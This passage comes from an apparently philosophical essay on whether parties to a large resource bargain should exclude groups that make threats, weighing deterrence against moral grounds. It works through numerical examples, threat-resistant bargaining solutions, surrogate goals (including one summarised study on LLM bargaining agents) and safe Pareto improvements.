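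Now suppose that shares are only gains from voluntary trade. Exclusion then leaves the welfarists at their baseline of 20. The ecologists are declining to do them a favour, as a customer may refuse to buy from a rude shopkeeper. Similarly, White sees nothing wrong with a car buyer threatening to go elsewhere. The ecologists' refusal is contrived by Elhauge's test, but it does not make them threat-makers because, like a secondary sanction, it only withholds something good.

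This second answer works best with only two parties. Suppose ten groups could each expect 20 if nobody made a deal. Nine form an alliance and exclude the tenth, which can expect only 5 in a contest against all the others. Each of the nine may say that it has merely declined to trade, but the tenth is 15 worse off than if there had been no bargain. A similar problem arises if each group's share is its weight in a joint goal that governs the whole universe, because a group with zero weight loses its say over its own territory as well as its gains from trade.

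Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, gives another reason to worry about a large alliance. He thinks coercion is objectionable because it creates inequalities of power, and so relationships like those between lords and peasants. He applies the same account to blackmail and to withholding aid. On this view, nine groups that could decide whether a tenth had any future would have objectionable power over it, even if they described all their actions as refusals to trade. They could reduce that power by binding themselves to the same rule and promising not to attack anyone they excluded.

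Both baselines may be partly right. Nobody made the distant galaxies, so every group plausibly has some claim to them before anyone bargains. It is much less plausible that the welfarists are entitled to the ecologists' help in getting rid of termites. The parties could leave a threat-maker with whatever it had a claim to and deny it only the gains from trading with them. The earlier calculations about Alice assumed a penalty of this kind. The more the parties took beyond those gains, the less they could rely on deterrence alone to justify the penalty.

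### How to recognise a pretext

People who abhor suffering might support the rule because they expect it to exclude sadists, and talk about deterrence only to persuade those who do not share their horror. One way to test this is to ask whether they would readmit a sadist who had credibly renounced threats, and whether they would exclude an ally who had made them.

| | Would exclude the threatening ally | Would keep the threatening ally |
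|---|---|---|
| **Would readmit the sadist** | Deterrence explains both decisions. | Threats count only when outsiders make them. |
| **Would not readmit the sadist** | Threats matter, but so do the sadist's values. | Values explain both decisions, and talk of threats is a pretext. |

Anyone can promise to treat allies and sadists alike, so the parties' past conduct is better evidence than their promises. They could also ask judges to decide cases without learning either side's goals. For most threats, the judges would need to know only how the accused group ranked the possible outcomes and whether it would have acted the same way if it could not have made threats.

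An honest excluder may still treat the two cases differently, because a sadist's renunciation can be harder to believe. Suppose trade with a readmitted group is worth $400 to Bob. If the group relapses into making threats and never backs down, each threat costs him $5,500 on average, as before. Ignoring any effect on other groups, and counting one threat per relapse, he should readmit the group if the chance of a relapse is below 400/5,500, or about 7 percent.

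The threatening gardeners dislike carrying out their threats, so perhaps they back down half the time when Bob refuses. One of their threats then costs him $3,000 on average, and he can accept a 13 percent chance of relapse. If the sadists never back down, he has good reason to want their chance of relapse to be about half that. But this doesn't justify demanding near certainty from the sadists while accepting an ally's word. He should treat the groups differently only to the extent that one is more dangerous, and any further difference probably comes from his opinion of their goals.

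Excluding those who make threats can be just even if some parties support the rule because they dislike the values it excludes, in the same way that a law against theft can be just even if some people voted for it because they disliked the local thieves. But this holds only if the parties apply the rule evenly. Using it as a pretext weakens the deterrence that was supposed to justify it. If the sadists realise that they will never get back in, they have no reason to give up threats, and other groups will suspect that their own values might be excluded next.

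### When threats stop paying

An instrumental reason for exclusion lasts only as long as exclusion prevents threats. Suppose Bob and everyone like him become much better at refusing, so the chance of payment falls from 50 to 20 percent. Alice would then lose $200 on average by making her threat, even without exclusion. Refusing to trade with her would cost Bob $400 and, on these assumptions, deter nobody, so he would need another reason to keep excluding her for what she did long ago.

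The best reply is that threats may have become unprofitable because of the rule. When the chance of payment is 50 percent, for example, only the prospect of losing trade makes Alice's threat unprofitable. The parties might see no threats for a thousand years, abolish the rule because they think they no longer need it, and then face new threats. So they may have good reason to keep the rule permanently, though they could do so without permanently excluding any particular group.

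The instrumental ground may also require the parties to keep a group out for some time after it has reformed. If Alice could expect to return soon enough to lose only $200 in trade, she would gain $50 on average by making the threat. The parties could therefore fix the length of exclusion in advance, as courts do with prison sentences, rather than readmit her as soon as she changes.

This reply, however, could justify excluding a group's descendants forever, even those who have never threatened anyone and find the old threats shameful. That might be the best way to deter groups that care a great deal about how much their values will shape the distant future. Rawls's account rules this out, because he allows restrictions only while there is a danger, and denies that we may suppress some people's liberty simply to create more for others. If the parties rely on deterrence instead, they would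 need a moral limit on punishing people for what others have done.

A moral objection to a group's goals does not justify excluding its members permanently either. If the sadists' descendants lose all interest in suffering, Harsanyi would have no preference left to exclude. He could say that nobody should ever count a wish to cause suffering, but that would permanently exclude the wish, not a population. The greatest risk of permanent exclusion comes from the bargain itself. If the parties divide everything at once and never reopen the division, even a group they meant to exclude briefly may find nothing left when it returns.

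### Where the two grounds meet

The grounds clearly differ on the threatening gardeners, whom only the instrumental ground excludes, and on the sadists who demand nothing, because only the moral ground rejects their wish for suffering. People who rely on different grounds could still support a common rule against threats. An ecologist might support it because threats use a lot of resources, a welfarist because they increase suffering, and someone who agrees with White because they wrong the people who receive them. The three would disagree only about whether to go beyond that rule.

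Excluding threats is harder to separate from judging values when the rule applies to value systems, because these include scruples about means. If the parties exclude the threatening gardeners for lacking such a scruple, before they have threatened anyone, they are excluding them for part of what they value. The parties can say that this part makes the gardeners dangerous without calling it abhorrent, as an insurer can refuse a reckless driver without thinking him wicked. But they are no longer responding only to conduct, and it is even harder to avoid judging the gardeners' values if the parties have to guess at the missing scruple from the gardeners' other goals.

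Exclusion is also harder to justify without judging a group's values when the group wants to cause harm for its own sake. Suppose a group plans to create suffering in a neighbour's territory and demands nothing. The other parties can't justify excluding it as a way to make extortion unprofitable, because it isn't extorting anyone. They could still exclude it to deter the harm, but they would first have to decide which harms were serious enough. They might agree easily about invasion, since almost every group wants to control its own territory. They would agree much less about what the group did at home, where the main objection would be that the suffering was bad.

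Someone who finds sadists' values abhorrent can act on that view without getting others to adopt it as a rule. If shares are gains from voluntary trade, she can refuse to build monuments for sadists while supporting a common rule that excludes only those who make threats. But if nearly everyone makes the same choice, the sadists will have no trade, just as if the rule had excluded them for their values.

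## The costs of excluding the wrong parties, and narrower rules

A rule against threat-makers can also exclude peaceful groups from trade if its enforcers cannot tell who is dangerous, especially groups that prepare to defend themselves. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that potential targets acquire strong counterthreats, but he warns that these may look exactly like preparations for extortion. Bob could also use his button to extort money from Alice, for example, and neighbours who see him building it don't know which use he intends. People who expect threats have the most reason to build such buttons, so excluding everyone who builds one would mainly hurt likely victims.

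In principle, the rule should not exclude hard bargainers, because it covers only threats to create something the target considers bad. But suppose a group tells the animal welfarists that it will cover a border galaxy with wilderness unless they buy the galaxy. This is a warning if the group really wants the wilderness, and a threat if it would otherwise have built cities. A group that wants a good price will exaggerate how much it likes wilderness, and judges may easily misjudge what it wants.

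The rule could also hurt minorities whose only leverage is disruption. On the curve in Tomasik's example, a minority that is certain to lose an all-out contest has a disagreement payoff of 0, while the majority has 100, and under Nash's rule the minority gets nothing. If the minority can reduce the majority's disagreement payoff to 90 through disruption, it gets about 18 and the majority gets 97. The majority doesn't need to make threats, because everyone knows that it would win. A rule that forbids disruption but still lets shares depend on who would win an all-out contest therefore favours the stronger party.

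Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, note that under majority rule a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. They add that people with some moral views could get nearly everything they want from a small fraction of all resources. Guaranteeing minorities such a fraction before banning disruption might therefore require the majority to give up very little.

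A rule that excludes whole value systems may punish people for threats made by others who share their goals. Suppose 3 of 100 communities of gardeners make threats, and outsiders exclude all 100. This could give the other 97 a reason to restrain the three, but only if the 97 have some power over them.

### How threat-makers could escape

Groups that are willing to extort others have good reason to deny it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that behaviour is one of the main sources of evidence about values. But a group that has never had a good opportunity for extortion may behave just like one that would never attempt it. If the parties rely on what groups say about themselves, they will exclude those that admit they are willing to make threats and accept those that lie about it. Concealment also makes moral trade harder, because groups need to know what their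 trading partners value.

A group that the parties judge only by its conduct gains nothing by lying about its values, but it could still make threats through a proxy. Suppose Alice lends her button to an associate whose own trade is worth only $50, pays the $500 if he has to press it, and keeps whatever Bob pays. If the others exclude only the associate and she compensates him for his lost trade, the threat is worthwhile for her when the chance of payment is above 37 percent. She can then find another associate. The parties could hold her responsible for what her associates do, but then her enemies could hire someone to make threats in her name.

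### Why mistakes weaken deterrence

Let *h* be the chance that the parties exclude a group that makes a threat, and *f* the chance that they exclude one that does not. If exclusion costs Alice *G*, she loses *hG* on average by making a threat, but she would have lost *fG* on average anyway. Only the difference deters her, so the effective penalty is

(*h* − *f*) × *G*.

With the $1,000 demand and the $500 cost of pressing the button, she gains on average only if the chance of payment is above [500 + (*h* − *f*) × *G*] / 1,500. The table shows the result when exclusion costs her $1,000.

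| How the parties decide | *h* | *f* | Effective penalty | Threat pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mistakes | 1 | 0 | $1,000 | 1 (never) |
| With frequent mistakes | 0.9 | 0.3 | $600 | 0.73 |
| With a stricter standard of proof | 0.7 | 0.05 | $650 | 0.77 |
| By goals alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0 | 0.33 |

The stricter standard lets more threat-makers escape exclusion, but it deters Alice slightly better because behaving well is more likely to protect her trade. If the parties respond to a missed threat by excluding more groups on weaker evidence, they may weaken deterrence. In the last row, Alice is equally likely to be excluded whether or not she makes a threat, so making one carries no penalty.

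Mistakes also waste trade. Suppose that 90 of 100 groups would never threaten anyone and the other ten might. With *f* at 0.3, the parties exclude 27 of the 90. If each exclusion costs the excluded group $1,000 and the others $400, the total loss is $37,800. At the earlier average of $5,500 per threat, the rule has to prevent about seven threats to make up for these mistakes.

Some excluded groups will fight, and both sides then lose what they would have gained from a bargain, even if the fighting destroys nothing. A group that had stayed peaceful only to protect its trade might also turn to extortion if it were excluded by mistake.

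Excluding threateners could provoke some of the harm that the policy is meant to prevent. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that powerful threateners might punish anyone who adopts a strategy that makes threateners worse off, in order to discourage such strategies. The punishment would target what the victim cares about most. Baumann does not consider this objection decisive, and thinks a firm commitment not to give in might still be valuable.

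### Rules that take less away

If the parties refuse to give in to threats but keep trading with threateners on other matters, they lose less when they mistake a sincere offer for a threat. Suppose they make this mistake with the sincere sadists and refuse to give them 3 galaxies. The sadists then fill 5 galaxies with suffering, but the two sides can still help each other build monuments. This rule fails, however, when targets cannot bring themselves to refuse, or when threateners gain from carrying out their threats.

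A second option is to reduce a threatener's share in proportion to the threat. Suppose the parties take away 40 cents of Alice's gains from trade for every dollar she demands. If she demands $1,000, she loses $400 and needs a 60 percent chance of payment to break even, the same as with a fixed penalty of $400. If she demands $4,000, that threshold falls to 20 percent under the fixed penalty but only to 47 percent under the proportional one. The proportional penalty also applies again to each new threat. But it can't exceed her gains from trade, so if those are only $1,000, the threshold for the $4,000 demand falls to one third.

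The parties would also have to measure the size of a threat. Demands are easier to measure than harm, but a small demand can come with a threat of enormous harm. The target and the threatener may disagree about how bad that harm would be because their values differ.

Another way to limit the harm from mistakes is to give excluded groups a way to be readmitted. Suppose a prompt review readmits two thirds of the groups excluded by mistake, but also one ninth of the real threat-makers. In the example with frequent mistakes, this lowers *h* from 0.9 to 0.8 and *f* from 0.3 to 0.1, which raises the effective penalty from $600 to $700. Readmission can therefore strengthen deterrence even if it lets some threat-makers back in, as long as the review can tell the two kinds of group apart. A review that readmitted half of each kind would cut the penalty to $300.

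The parties could reserve an excluded group's share of distant galaxies so that it has something to return to. They would give up little by doing so if nobody could reach those galaxies for a long time. They also need evidence that the group has reformed, but a group that has no dealings with anyone has few chances to show restraint. Starting with small trades and moving to larger ones would provide some evidence, although a patient threat-maker could behave well until it had regained its full share.

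### Bargaining as if nobody could make threats

The parties could also stop threats from affecting the shares. In Nash's 1953 model, by contrast, the players bargain from the threat point.

When players can pay each other in money that they value equally, the result has a simple form. If Alice and Bob have *S* between them, and carrying out the threats would leave them with *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ, Alice gets

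(*S* + *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ) / 2.

She therefore benefits from any threat that would hurt Bob more than it hurts her. They have $20,000 between them, and pressing her button would leave her with $9,500 and him with nothing. The formula gives her $14,750 and him $5,250, even though she never presses it. If Bob commits to pressing his own button in reply, she still gets $14,250. The counterthreat saves him only $500 because her threat would do much more damage than his.

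*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which extends this idea to more players. Its calculation divides the players into two opposing coalitions, each of which tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other's. This again rewards a coalition for being able to hurt its opponents while losing little itself.

If Alice and Bob instead start from the $10,000 that each would have if neither could make threats, her button gains her nothing. Nobody has to identify threat-makers, so there are no mistaken accusations to shut anyone out of trade. But the players must agree on what each would have without threats, and Alice must accept that starting point. If she expects Bob to give in to a direct threat, she will do better by threatening him than by bargaining this way. The parties might then need to penalize those who refuse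 these terms by excluding them from trade.

A more recent proposal, the ROSE value, is designed to resist threats without relying on a single agreed default. Giving players ways to destroy things does not change what they get, however destructive those options are. But the ROSE value can remove ordinary bargaining power. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays about one cent, so a baker who wanted to cover his costs would have to agree on a price before baking. The ROSE value can also give several answers to the same bargaining problem, so players may still fight over which to use, and some conditional threats could still affect the outcome.

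### Making carried-out threats less harmful

Surrogate goals may leave threats as common as before, but they are meant to make a refused threat harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 post.

Suppose Bob adopts the goal of preventing platinum spheres, and Alice threatens to make one instead of threatening to destroy his money. He still pays her $1,000 half the time, but when he refuses, he loses nothing he originally cared about. A threat now costs him $500 on average, down from $5,500, which weakens his case for excluding her. If exclusion costs him $400 for each person it fails to deter, it must now deter more than 44 percent of would-be threateners to be worthwhile, compared with about 7 percent before.

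The surrogate has to be as attractive a target as the original goal. If making a sphere costs Alice $50 more than pressing her button, she may threaten to press the button instead. Bob may not know what either would cost her. Baumann (2019) models this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Bob could make spheres a more tempting target, but this would weaken his bargaining position. He must also convince Alice that he cares about spheres, and she may not believe him unless he wastes resources on preventing them.

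*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports tests of the idea on AI agents built on language models. In each of 101 scenarios, someone threatened either to harm the person the agent represented, for example by spending $100 on negative advertising, or to burn the same amount of money. The researchers wanted the agent to give in equally often to both threats. Instructing it to do so worked poorly. Training the model on examples came much closer, as did having it detect a threat to burn money, translate this into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation without seeing the original. The translation method also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The researchers used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They tested only how targets responded, so the results do not show whether real threateners would switch to threatening to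 burn money.

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes a conflict in a way that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the conflict would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have.

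The parties often disagree about how the conflict would end. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which they don't need to agree. Two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. Before choosing, they sign a binding agreement that changes the payoffs as follows.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
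|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This keeps the strategic situation the same, so each player should choose as before, and no outcome is worse for either of them. The higher payoffs are possible because one player could also concede outright, giving the other 8 and itself 0. It would never do this without the agreement, but the total of 8 is more than the 6 they get when at least one swerves. Under the agreement, it sometimes concedes and is compensated in return. When both choose to dare, they randomly either clash or both swerve.

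Such agreements need enforcement. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study versions that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce these promises. Detecting a broken promise is easier than proving that one has adopted a new goal.

To see how often improvements of this kind exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games. Without payments, the various methods found an improvement in about 6 to 11 percent of games. Adding payments to agreements like the one above raised this to 46 percent, but in about 71 percent of those cases only one player could gain. Because the payoffs were random, these results are weak evidence of how often real conflicts could be improved, but they suggest that payments help a great deal.

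The players could do even better by selling a contract to an outsider. Suppose their payoffs total 6 in every outcome except when both dare, when they total −18. Each privately chooses whether to dare or swerve, but they agree to always carry out an outcome worth 6. They then divide the money so that each gets the payoff their choices would have produced. If both chose to dare, this leaves a surplus of 24, which goes to whoever holds the contract. An outsider who thinks this has a 1 in 36 chance of happening would pay up to two thirds of a unit for the contract, and the players could share the price. A bargain that included everyone would leave no outsider to buy the contract, but groups in separate conflicts could swap contracts with each other.

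Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and his co-authors offer a partial solution for computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting. Each prefers a different slot, worth 3 to its own side and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If each insists on its favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. Under their proposal, each program lists the alternatives it would accept if the first attempt failed, and can adjust the list to the other program. They show that each player then has reason to accept enough alternatives to guarantee both at least 1, the least either gets from any efficient outcome. This assumes that neither program punishes the other for being willing to renegotiate, which a threatener might well do if it took that willingness as a sign of weakness.

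Exclusion can prevent agreements that would limit the damage from conflict. If Bob refuses all dealings with Alice, he cannot agree to a lottery with her or sign a contract that would make a clash less destructive. The other parties could deny her ordinary trade but still allow agreements that only limit damage. However, anything she gains from such an agreement offsets part of her penalty. An agreement that benefited only Bob would avoid this, but she would have little reason to sign it.
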